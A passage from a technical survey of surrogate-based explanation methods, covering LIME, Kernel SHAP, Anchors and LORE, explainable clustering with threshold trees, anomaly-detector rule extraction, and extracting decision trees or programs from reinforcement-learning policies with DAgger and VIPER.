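The theory also shows that LIME gives no weight to features that the black box ignores, and that small changes to the black box change the explanation only slightly. If the black box is linear, each weight is proportional to the true coefficient, though the constant differs between features. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis that measured closeness differently, reports weights of 11.4 and −4.1 for the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$. Narrowing the width from 1 to 0.53 made the second feature disappear from the explanation. Changing the width can't remove a feature from the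 explanation of a linear model under the default settings, but it reversed the sign of a weight for a non-linear model of wine data.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a similar formula for the limit and finds that LIME gives sensible explanations of linear models and simple trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth image models, LIME's weights resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients measure each pixel's effect by averaging the model's slope along a path from a blank image to the real one.

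### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights for queries are heuristic. They started from the properties an explanation should have, then derived the weights. They wanted three:

- **Local accuracy:** the baseline plus all the feature effects equals the black box's score for $x$.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from $x$ gets no effect.
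- **Consistency:** if the black box changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its effect doesn't fall.

Only one set of effects satisfies all three, the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. To compute them, reveal the features one at a time, record how much each changes the score, and average over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are known, the value for feature $i$ is

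$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

For the review "not good", revealing "good" first raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, while revealing it after "not" lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.1. The value for "good" is the average of these changes, +0.4 and −0.3, or +0.05. The value for "not" is the average of −0.1 and −0.8, or −0.45. Adding both values to the starting score gives 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.45 = 0.1, which equals the black box's score for the review.

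Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces these values if the penalty is dropped and each query has the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d - |z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features that are on. This version is Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off. In practice this means that the surrogate must match the black box exactly on those two queries. As *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains, game theorists had already fitted sums like this to games, and different weights lead to different known solutions.

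With four features, Kernel SHAP gives a query a weight of 0.25 if it keeps one or three features and 0.125 if it keeps two. A query with almost everything removed therefore gets as much weight as one with almost nothing removed, whereas LIME's weights fall with each removal. Kernel SHAP is local only in that it accounts for the difference between a baseline and one particular score, which may be little help in predicting the effect of a small change to the input. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the two weightings divide non-linear effects among features quite differently.

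Removing a feature is also harder in a table than in a text. The bank's model can't score an applicant without a debt figure, so the method must supply one. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average score given the known features. To simplify the calculation, they fill in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, which can again produce impossible applicants.

The way unknown features are filled in can change how much effect each feature is assigned. Suppose two features are always equal and average 0, the black box returns the first, and both are 1 for the chosen input. Filling in the unknown feature independently gives the first feature an effect of 1 and the second an effect of 0. Filling it in based on the known feature's value gives each an effect of 0.5. The independent method describes the formula that the black box uses, while the dependent method describes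 how informative each feature is about the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the correctness of Kernel SHAP depends on this choice. *shapr* (2025) provides software for the dependent method.

### Instability between runs

Forty features have $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, on/off combinations, so LIME and Kernel SHAP work from a random sample. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) stresses that the proof for Kernel SHAP assumes that every combination is available, although simulations show that far fewer can come close to the full result. Because of this sampling, two runs on the same input can rank the features differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook this uncertainty in LIME.

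A narrow neighbourhood makes the problem worse. Suppose there are ten on/off features, each missing feature cuts a query's weight by 90%, and the software switches every feature on or off with equal chance. Most queries then have almost no weight, and 5,000 queries have an effective sample size of only about 30 by the usual formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). *GLIME* (2023) proves an upper limit on the number of samples LIME needs for its weights to settle. The limit includes a factor of $2^{4d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so each extra feature multiplies it by 16, but LIME may need far fewer samples in practice. Drawing nearby queries more often and weighting all queries equally is a simple remedy. The regression converges to the same answer and wastes far fewer queries.

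Kernel SHAP already draws combinations in proportion to their weights, and recent work has removed some of the remaining noise. If chance alone leads the program to draw one combination three times and another of the same size once, counting draws gives the first three times the influence. The repeats add no information when the black box returns the same score each time. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) examines this weighting step, and *shapr* uses a corrected weight,

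$$w = \frac{q}{1 - (1 - q)^L},$$

where $q$ is the chance of drawing the combination on one try and $L$ is the number of draws. The denominator is the chance of drawing it at least once. With $q = 0.01$ and $L = 100$, both combinations get 0.01/0.634 = 0.016.

The shortage of queries is more severe with language models. The on/off features can be words in a prompt, and the output can be the probability of a given answer or, as in the 2026 work on SMILE mentioned earlier, the distance between the original response and the new one. A prompt of 300 words has far too many combinations to cover. If the investigator switches whole sentences on and off instead, a document of 12 sentences has only 4,096 combinations, but the explanation can't show which word in a sentence mattered. A model that samples its responses at random also adds noise, so each altered prompt may need several queries. A prompt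 with random words deleted is unlike anything a user would type, so it is doubtful that the model's response to it helps much in explaining the original response.

More queries reduce the differences between runs, but explanations can still change abruptly between nearby inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that LIME's bins could explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed in 2018. Omitting the bins would remove this possible cause. Some abrupt changes are legitimate, because if the black box treats two similar applicants very differently, their explanations should differ too.

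### Rules for one prediction: Anchors and LORE

LIME's weighted sum doesn't show how far from the chosen input it still applies. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the sum with a rule. Inputs that satisfy the rule get the same answer from the black box with high probability. Alibi's *Anchors*, the manual for a software version of the method, presents this as a remedy for LIME's limitation.

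A rule $A$ is a set of conditions that the chosen input $x$ meets. Its precision is the share of altered inputs meeting those conditions on which the black box gives the same answer as on $x$:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big].$$

The user sets a required precision $\tau$, such as 0.95, and a tolerated risk of error $\delta$. The algorithm builds rules one condition at a time and queries the black box on altered inputs until the answers show, with at most a $\delta$ risk of error, that a rule's precision is at least $\tau$. Among the rules that pass, it picks the one with the highest coverage. For a single rule fixed in advance, 59 unanimous answers would be enough at $\tau = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, by the same calculation as for TREPAN's leaves, but comparing many rules takes more.

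The single rule from the bank's coverage table, which refuses applicants with debts above 40% of their income, would be a good anchor for an applicant with debts of 55%. It has a precision of 99% and covers a quarter of applicants, so she can see that nothing else in her file was likely to matter. It doesn't show what would get her approved, because it is only a sufficient condition for refusal. An applicant near the decision boundary may need a long rule that covers almost nobody else.

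The guarantee also applies only to the distribution of altered inputs, so a rule with 95% precision on invented applicants may do worse on real ones. The Alan Turing Institute lists further drawbacks: continuous features must first be cut into bins, the search may find no rule that meets a strict requirement, and checking precision takes many queries.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced LORE, which explains both the decision and what could change it. LORE generates neighbours of the chosen input with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates candidate inputs and keeps the fittest. It generates one group that gets the same answer as the chosen input and another that gets a different answer, then fits a decision tree to both. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes these neighbours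 as a balanced set. Balance matters because random samples around an applicant far from the decision boundary might all be refusals, leaving the tree no second class to separate them from.

The chosen input's path through the tree gives the rule for the decision. Paths that lead to the other decision give counterfactual rules, and LORE keeps those that require the fewest changes. Suppose LORE's tree for one applicant matched the analyst's three-test tree. Her debts are 45% of income, she missed a payment last year, and she has been in her job for three years. The rule is "refuse if debts are above 40% of income". Two counterfactual rules require debts of at most 40%. One also requires no missed payment, and the other requires at least five years in the job.

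*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), by the LORE team, argues that such rules are easier to follow than LIME's weights. The rules still describe the tree, so a counterfactual rule can be wrong about the black box wherever the tree is. A user can easily check a rule by changing the applicant's details as it suggests and querying the black box again. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets users add their own constraints to questions about a surrogate tree and leave some details of the input unspecified. An applicant could then ask only for changes she can make. State and colleagues note that the answers depend on the tree's fidelity to the black box.

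### When explanations disagree

Different methods may explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed practitioners and compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on tabular data, text and images. They measured, among other things, how many top features two explanations share and whether those features have the same sign in both. Disagreement was common, and practitioners mostly dealt with it by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

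For "not good", the proximity weights used above give "good" an effect of −0.07, while Kernel SHAP gives it +0.05. Both explanations rank the two words in the same order, and neither is wrong. The signs differ because the proximity weights give more weight to versions close to the full review, where "good" follows "not", while Kernel SHAP weights that case and the case where "good" appears alone equally.

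Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) generalise this reply. They treat LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods as local approximations of the same function, with different neighbourhoods and measures of error, and conclude that no single method can be best for all neighbourhoods. This explains much of the disagreement, but it helps only users who know which neighbourhood they care about. The refused applicant probably has a specific question, such as whether paying off a loan would help, and the default settings weren't chosen to answer it.

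### Impossibility results

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that some popular methods can't be relied on for questions like hers. Their results cover methods that are complete, meaning the effects add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, and linear, meaning the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. If the black box could be any model from a rich enough class, such as neural networks, using these effects to infer how it responds to changes in the input can be no better than guessing.

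An example with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the score depends only on income rank, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one applicant's rank is 0.7. Model A returns the rank itself. Model B does the same except between 0.6 and 0.8, where it returns 1.4 minus the rank. Both models score her at 0.7 and have an average score of 0.5, so the Shapley value of her income is +0.2 in both. If her rank rises to 0.75, her score rises to 0.75 under model A but falls to 0.65 under model B.

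The theorem doesn't show how often trained models behave like model B. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, so anyone who knows the average can work out the direction of the effect. The sign alone can still mislead a reader. If debt lowers the score and an applicant has less debt than average, her debt gets a positive Shapley value, even though more debt would lower her score.

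LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But with the default bins, it would still give her income a positive weight under both models. Without bins, LIME behaves much like a gradient method, according to Agarwal and colleagues, whom Garreau and von Luxburg cite. A narrow enough neighbourhood would then show that model B slopes downwards at 0.7.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly to answer it. For this applicant, a single query at 0.75 distinguishes the two models. This approach takes many more queries when the question involves many features at once, because the number of combinations to try grows as it does for Kernel SHAP.

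## Surrogates for clusterings and other unsupervised models

Suppose the bank also runs a program that sorts its customers into five clusters. The analyst can fit a tree to the cluster numbers as she did to the vendor's decisions. She can measure the tree's fidelity in the usual way, but not its accuracy, because there is no record of which cluster a customer truly belongs to. The same problem arises with a program that scores payments by how unusual they are, or one that places customers on a map. Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019), in *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, leave out accuracy measures for this reason.

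Cluster numbers are also arbitrary. If a second run finds the same five clusters but numbers them differently, a tree fitted to the first run could have a fidelity of zero on the second. The analyst has to match up the numbers first, or check only whether each pair of customers shares a cluster in both runs. A surrogate that averages the numbers is also unsuitable, since a customer halfway between clusters 1 and 3 may have nothing in common with cluster 2.

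A faithful tree doesn't show that the clusters are real. Suppose customers' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60 and the program is k-means, which picks $k$ centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. With $k = 2$ it splits the customers at 40, and a tree with that one test has a fidelity of 100%, although the ages have no gap there. Fresh samples would give nearly the same split, so stability doesn't show that the clusters are real either. The split also cuts the total squared distance by 75% compared with a single centre at the average age, because halving the range of evenly spread data cuts its variance to a quarter. To argue that the clusters are real, the analyst would have to show that k-means does better on her customers than on comparable data without clusters.

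### Threshold trees

Clusters from k-means are hard to describe because a cluster can have a boundary with each of the others, and each boundary can depend on every feature. With forty features, a boundary is a weighted sum of up to forty terms. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) proposed describing the clusters with a threshold tree, which tests one feature at a time and has exactly one leaf per cluster, so a tree for five clusters has only four tests.

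Their algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), builds the tree from the top:

1. Take a set of reference centres, for instance from k-means, and label each point with its nearest centre.
2. At a node with two or more centres, consider every single-feature test that leaves at least one centre on each side.
3. Choose the test that separates the fewest points from their own centres.
4. Ignore those misplaced points when choosing later tests, and repeat on each side.
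5. Stop when every leaf has one centre.

In an example with five clusters, the four tests misplaced 1, 2, 12 and 0 points. The algorithm doesn't need to query the clustering on new points. An analyst who has only the data and each point's cluster number can compute the centres, since a k-means centre is the average of the points in its cluster.

An ordinary tree learner can do much worse, as Dasgupta and colleagues show with an example of 1,002 points. Two tight groups of 500 are centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the other two points, at (−2, $v$) and (2, $v$), form a third cluster far above them. ID3, a standard learner, first separates the two big groups because that removes the most uncertainty about the labels, but this split also separates the two distant points. With only three leaves allowed, one of the distant points has to share a leaf with a big group.

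The resulting tree gives 1,001 of the 1,002 points the right label, a fidelity of 99.9%. But at $v = 100$, the squared distances within its leaves total about 10,000, compared with about 8 for the reference clusters. IMM would first separate the distant pair from everything else, with no mistakes. A fourth leaf would fix ID3's tree here, but the example extends to larger trees.

### The price of explainability

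Dasgupta and colleagues wanted the tree to replace the original clustering, so they judged it by how compact its own clusters are. The price of explainability is the ratio

$$\text{price}(T) = \frac{\text{cost}(T)}{\text{cost}(\text{reference})}.$$

The k-means cost is the total squared distance from points to their centres. The k-medians cost is the total unsquared distance, measured as the sum of absolute differences across features. The tree's cost uses new centres, computed from the points in each leaf.

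An example with a diagonal boundary shows where the extra cost comes from. Suppose six customers have scores for age and income, where 0 is average. The best k-means clustering with two centres puts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in one cluster and (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, −1) in the other. The centres are (2/3, 2/3) and (−2/3, −2/3), and the cost is 8/3, or about 2.67. The boundary is the line where age and income add up to 0.

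A single test can't follow that line. The test "age ≤ 0.5" puts (0, 1) with the lower cluster, and the other possible splits are mirror images of this one. The new centres are (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.25), and the sum of squared distances to them is 0.5 + 3.75 = 4.25, about 1.59 times the original clustering's 2.67. The fidelity is 5/6, or 83%.

A second test, "income ≤ 0.5", would put the misplaced customer back in her cluster. The tree would then have three leaves for two clusters and a price of 1. *SpEx* (2025) notes that a more expressive kind of tree can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though such a tree is arguably less explainable. Extra leaves seem acceptable when the tree is meant to explain an existing clustering, while the limit of one leaf per cluster makes more sense when the tree will replace that clustering.

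A tree can also have a low price and low fidelity, the reverse of the ID3 example. If customers are spread evenly over a disc, k-means with two centres can split it along any diameter at the same cost. If the program happened to choose a diagonal and the tree splits vertically, the price is exactly 1 but the fidelity is only 75%, so the tree would be a good replacement for the clustering but a poor explanation of it.

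### How large the price can get

Most of the theory concerns the worst case over all data sets. In the table, $O(k)$ means at most a constant times $k$, $\Omega(k)$ means at least a constant times $k$, and $H_{k-1}$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(k-1)$.

| | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| First guarantee, from IMM | $O(k)$ | $O(k^2)$ |
| Best guarantee known | $1 + H_{k-1}$ | $O(k \ln \ln k)$ |
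| Unavoidable on some data | about $\ln k$ | $\Omega(k)$ |

For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that some single test increases the k-medians objective by a factor of at most 2, and some single test increases the k-means objective by a factor of at most 4. For more clusters, IMM guarantees a factor of at most $2h + 1$ for k-medians and $8hk + 2$ for k-means, where $h$ is the depth of the tree and $k$ is the number of clusters. With five clusters and a depth of 4, these bounds are 9 and 162, and the k-means bound is too large to be reassuring.

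The best k-medians guarantee comes from choosing tests at random, uniformly among those that separate centres. Suppose a point at the origin has its own centre one unit away along one feature, and another centre is $D$ units away along a second feature. A random cut separates the point from its own centre with probability $1/(1+D)$, and the point then ends up with the centre at distance $D$. Its expected distance is

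$$\frac{D}{1+D}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{1+D}\cdot D = \frac{2D}{1+D},$$

which stays below 2 however large $D$ is. A distant centre makes a mistake more expensive but also less likely. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that the expected price of this method is at most $1 + H_{k-1}$ for any number of clusters. For ten clusters that is 3.83, whereas IMM's guarantee is 19 if the tree has its maximum depth of 9. They also constructed data on which every tree has a price of about $\ln k$ or more, so for k-medians there is little left to improve.

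This balance no longer holds when the distances are squared. In the same example, the expected squared distance is $(D + D^2)/(1 + D) = D$, which grows without bound as $D$ increases. Gupta and colleagues therefore choose each gap between centres with probability proportional to its squared length, which favours cuts in wide gaps. In the example, this reduces the expected squared distance to $2D^2/(1 + D^2)$, again below 2.

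With many centres, a long distance may consist of many short gaps, and on some data any single cut raises the k-means cost by a factor proportional to $k$, which gives the lower bound. A tree also makes cuts at several levels, and their combined effect adds a further factor of $\ln k$ in the older guarantee of $O(k \ln k)$. Gupta and colleagues showed that these two effects can't both be at their worst together. Where single cuts raise the cost most, they also divide the centres fairly evenly, so the increases shrink from level to level, roughly like $k + k/2 + k/4 + \dots$, and total only a constant times $k$. The proof gives a slightly weaker bound for the intermediate cases, which leaves the factor of $\ln \ln k$.

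They conjecture that the lower bound is tight. Two years later, *SpEx* still describes their k-means guarantee as tight up to a factor of $\ln \ln k$. This gap matters little in practice, since $\ln \ln k$ is still below 2 at 1,000 clusters. In *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I*, Kulkarni (2026) used an AI research agent to find a deterministic method for k-medians that reaches $1 + H_{k-1}$ when the number of clusters or features is fixed. AI reviewers checked the agent's proofs, but no proof assistant verified them.

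Trees often do much better on real data than in the worst case. For data drawn from a mixture of groups, Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models*, bound how many times larger a tree's k-medians objective can be than that of the unrestricted clustering. Their bound is 1 plus a ratio: the average distance between a point's own centre and the centre in its leaf, divided by the average distance between a point and its own centre. If a tree misplaces 2% of points, and the centres involved are five times as far apart as the average distance between a point and its own centre, the bound is 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.10. Gupta and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tree whose objective is within a factor of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln k$ of the best tree's for a given data set.

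### Rules from anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector labels each input normal or anomalous, so a surrogate can treat it as a classifier with one rare class. Barbado and colleagues studied the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the dense part of the data. The user caps the share of points left outside, and they chose a cap of 10%. The detector could therefore flag up to a tenth of a data set in which nothing was wrong, and a faithful surrogate would reproduce those false alarms.

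Their rules are boxes, such as "normal if the engine temperature is between 70 and 95 degrees and the speed is below 3,000 revolutions". A box also shows what would make an anomalous case normal. For example, an engine at 104 degrees that meets the speed condition would have to cool to 95. One version of the method builds the boxes by grouping the normal points into two clusters and drawing a box around each. If a box contains an anomaly, the method splits that cluster in two and repeats the process.

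Barbado and colleagues compared this version with other rule extractors on six data sets, including seismic readings, medical records and vehicle data from the telecommunications company Telefónica. They extracted rules for both normal and anomalous points, and counted only rules with no exceptions in the data. On average, the boxes covered 83% of the points they were meant to explain, compared with 28% for a decision tree. But the method produced about 287 boxes with 29 conditions each, while the tree produced about 8 rules with 6 conditions each. That is too much to read in full, though a person could look up the box that applies to a particular case.

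They argue that rules without exceptions make it unnecessary to measure fidelity, but their results suggest otherwise. The boxes agreed with the detector on only 58% of synthetic points close to typical examples. This test treats a point outside every box as belonging to the opposite class, so gaps between the boxes probably account for some of the disagreement. Anyone using the boxes to predict the detector's answer on new cases would run into the same gaps.

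Suitable queries are also hard to find. *Genos* (2024), a paper on network intrusion detection, distilled detectors into decision trees using only harmless traffic, and the trees missed many attacks that the original detectors caught. A tree learner needs examples from both sides of a boundary, and harmless traffic provides very few from the attack side.

Generating inputs at random can produce the opposite problem. Suppose a detector labels an input normal only when all forty features fall in the middle 80% of their ranges. A uniformly random input is then normal with probability $0.8^{40}$, or about 1 in 7,500, so almost all the training data would be anomalies. Starting from real inputs and changing a few features at a time should give a better mix, and the changed inputs would lie closer to the frontier.

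### Explaining maps

Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP place data with many features on a flat map, where similar points tend to stay close together. People use the maps to look for clusters and outliers, but a map doesn't show which features determine a point's position. *Local Explanation of Dimensionality Reduction* (2022) adapts LIME to this problem. Each position has two coordinates, so a full local explanation needs a weighted sum for each.

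The two sets of weights are as arbitrary as cluster numbers. t-SNE scores a map by how well it preserves which points are neighbours, using only the distances between points on the map, and rotating the map does not change those distances. Suppose one extra year of age moves a customer 0.6 units across the map and 0.8 units up. After a suitable rotation, the same year moves her 1 unit across and none up. The length of the move, $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1$, stays the same, so it is safer to report than either weight. Standard t-SNE also has no formula for placing a new point, so an investigator who wants to query altered customers must add a placement rule or rerun the program, which may move all the other customers.

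*Opening the black-box of Neighbor Embedding with Hotelling's T2 statistic and Q-residuals* (2022) argues that local explanations of this kind take a lot of computation and don't explain the overall directions of a map. It explains directions in UMAP maps with principal component analysis, which summarises the data by a few weighted sums of the original features. The weights are readable, but in a map that bends and stretches the data, the same direction may mean different things in different places.

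Explaining regions of the map avoids the need to interpret its axes. The analyst can circle an island of customers, label each customer as inside or outside it, and fit a tree to the labels using the original features. *VERA* (Poličar and Zupan, 2024) automates a similar task by finding informative regions and annotating them with user-supplied features. In its evaluation, the annotated maps supported typical exploratory tasks and took users significantly less time and effort. However, t-SNE can draw separate islands from data that have no clusters, and a clear label may make such an island more convincing.

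An annotation can also be true of a region without singling it out. Suppose 180 of the 200 customers on an island are over 60, and another 2,000 customers over 60 are elsewhere on the map. "Over 60" fits most of the island's customers, but only about 8% of that age group is on the island, so age alone can't explain why those 180 customers are there.

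## Surrogates for reinforcement-learning policies

Copying a policy is harder than copying a classifier because a surrogate that acts in place of the black box can reach states that the black box never visits. In classification, the surrogate's mistakes do not affect later inputs, so the bank's next applicant is the same whether or not the analyst's tree was right about the last one.

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the black box on 99% of the states that the black box visits, an episode lasts 200 steps, and the errors are independent. The chance of an episode without an error is $0.99^{200} = 0.134$, so 87% of episodes contain at least one. The surrogate is wrong on an average of 2 steps per episode if it always recovers at once, but on about 114 if it never recovers because the states after a mistake are unlike any in its training data.

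Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general worst case. If a copy has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the states the original policy visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the copy's total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the original's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the copy can err, and the other from the number of steps that an error can affect. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, doubling an episode from 100 steps to 200 raises this limit from 10 to 40.

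### Querying the states that the surrogate reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects answers from the black box in the states that the surrogate visits. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Run the black box and record the states and its actions.
2. Fit a surrogate to the records.
3. Run the surrogate, and query the black box for the action it would have taken in each state.
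4. Add these answers to all the earlier records, refit the surrogate, and return to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

For example, a surrogate that steers a car may drift towards the kerb. If the black box always stays in the middle of the road, the first records contain no examples of steering back from the kerb. In the next round, the investigator queries the black box near the kerb to learn how it would steer back.

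DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with roughly $uT\varepsilon$. The term $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best available surrogate on the states collected over all rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the black box takes over afterwards. If the black box can recover in a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. If one wrong action loses the game, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is then no better than $T^2\varepsilon$.

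Without these extra queries, the method can fail. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs that imitate a neural network driving a simulated racing car. When they queried the network only on its own laps, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap on either of two tracks. When they also queried it on the programs' laps, the search found programs that could finish a lap on both tracks.

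### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

DAgger gives every disagreement equal weight. In the video game Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way hardly matters while the ball is travelling away, but it loses a point when the ball is about to pass. A small tree has few tests, so they should be used for the moments that matter. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) built this idea into an algorithm called VIPER.

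VIPER needs the black box's Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the black box. Write $f$ for the black box, $g$ for the surrogate, and $V(s) = Q(s, f(s))$ for the value of letting the black box choose. The cost of using the surrogate's action for one step is then $V(s) - Q(s, g(s))$. Bastani and colleagues show that these costs account for the whole difference in reward:

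$$\text{reward}(f) - \text{reward}(g) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim g}\big[V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t, g(s_t))\big].$$

The subscript $t$ allows values to depend on the time remaining, and the states $s_t$ come from running the surrogate. If the surrogate and the original policy choose different but equally good actions, the disagreement adds nothing to the sum.

VIPER collects states as DAgger does and gives each one a weight equal to the cost of the worst action there:

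$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

VIPER then draws a new training set from the collected states, with probabilities proportional to these weights, and fits a tree to it with CART. After the last round, it returns the tree that performs best in validation. Resampling lets VIPER use an ordinary tree learner unmodified.

Suppose the collection has 900 quiet states with a weight of 0.02 and 100 critical ones with a weight of 1. The critical states are 10% of the collection but about 85% (100/118) of the new training set. A tree that was wrong on all the critical states and right on the rest would match 90% of the original examples but only about 15% of the resampled ones. The weight is a little crude because it depends on the worst action, not the one the tree is likely to confuse with the right one. A state with two good actions and one disastrous one gets a high weight even if the tree would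 only confuse the two good ones.

The theory covers a more general algorithm, Q-DAgger. With enough rounds, the total reward of one of its surrogates falls short of the black box's by at most about $T\varepsilon_N$, plus a term that hardly grows with $T$. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average weighted error achievable by any single surrogate in the class over all $N$ rounds. The bound no longer contains the factor $u$ because the weights already account for the reward lost through mistakes, so a surrogate can have a good guarantee if it is accurate in the critical states. The proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have. Bastani and colleagues therefore describe VIPER's use of CART as a heuristic, and the evidence for its trees is experimental.

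VIPER also needs the Q-values of the actions that a policy rejects, but a vendor's policy might return only "up" or "down" when queried. For networks with no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues replace the Q-value with the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. If it gives "up" 98% and the other two actions 1% each, the state's weight is $\ln(0.98/0.01) = 4.6$, whereas probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% give a weight of only 0.3. This assumes that the network is most confident where a mistake would lose the most reward, which may not be true, and it still requires probabilities. An investigator who sees only actions can use DAgger instead, or estimate the Q-values by trying each action in a simulator and letting the black box choose the actions that follow.

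### How large the trees are

Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees from policies for four tasks. These included cart-pole, where the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. Another was half-cheetah, where the policy controls a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
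|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the maximum possible. The cart-pole tree has a single test and two leaves, which suggests that the task is too easy to reveal much about extraction methods.

VIPER's weights made the trees much smaller on Atari Pong. The smallest tree with a perfect score of 21 had 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger. For a score of 20, the sizes were 127 and 3,459. Going from 20 to 21 with VIPER therefore took six times as many nodes. A person can follow one path through a tree of 769 nodes but can't understand the whole tree, and the half-cheetah tree is readable only in principle. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a program could check, rather than trees that people could read.

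### Proving properties of a tree

In toy Pong, the goal was to prove that the paddle never misses. The ball starts in the upper half of a field 20 units high and moves at least 1 unit vertically per step. It is enough to prove that the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from there. The decision tree that controls the paddle and the rules for bouncing both divide the states into regions with linear rules, so 40 steps of play can be written as a formula of linear inequalities. The Z3 solver then searches for a starting state from which the ball fails to return in time.

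Z3 found a failure in a decision tree that had played perfectly in tests. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss. Bastani and colleagues added a rule at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in those states, and Z3 then proved that the tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked. Each Z3 check took less than five seconds.

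The original network didn't fail from that starting state, so only the tree had the fault. This limits what verification can contribute to model induction, because a fault in a surrogate may not exist in the black box, and a proof about the surrogate applies to the black box only if the two agree on every state the proof covers. The proof applies in full when someone deploys the tree in place of the network.

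Other checks on the trees were narrower. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used Z3 to prove that the tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the original network nor its tree was stable in the control-engineering sense of settling at the target position, because the reward only required that the pole not fall. To prove stability, they had to extract another tree from a controller designed for it.

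For Atari Pong, measuring how far the inputs could change without changing the tree's action took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. On a comparable neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four of those states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

### Programs that drive a car

Verma and colleagues used programs as surrogates because a program can refer to past observations and do arithmetic. The user supplies a sketch, which is a grammar that limits the program's form. For the racing car, the sketch allowed if-then choices among PID controllers. These are standard controllers that correct an error based on its present size, its recent total and its latest change.

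The search starts with programs that imitate the network well and picks the one with the highest reward. In each round it generates programs with a similar structure, tunes their constants, and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. It stops when the reward no longer improves. One resulting program controls acceleration with two of the 29 available sensors. Its target engine speed is 0.44 (on the simulator's scale) when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise.

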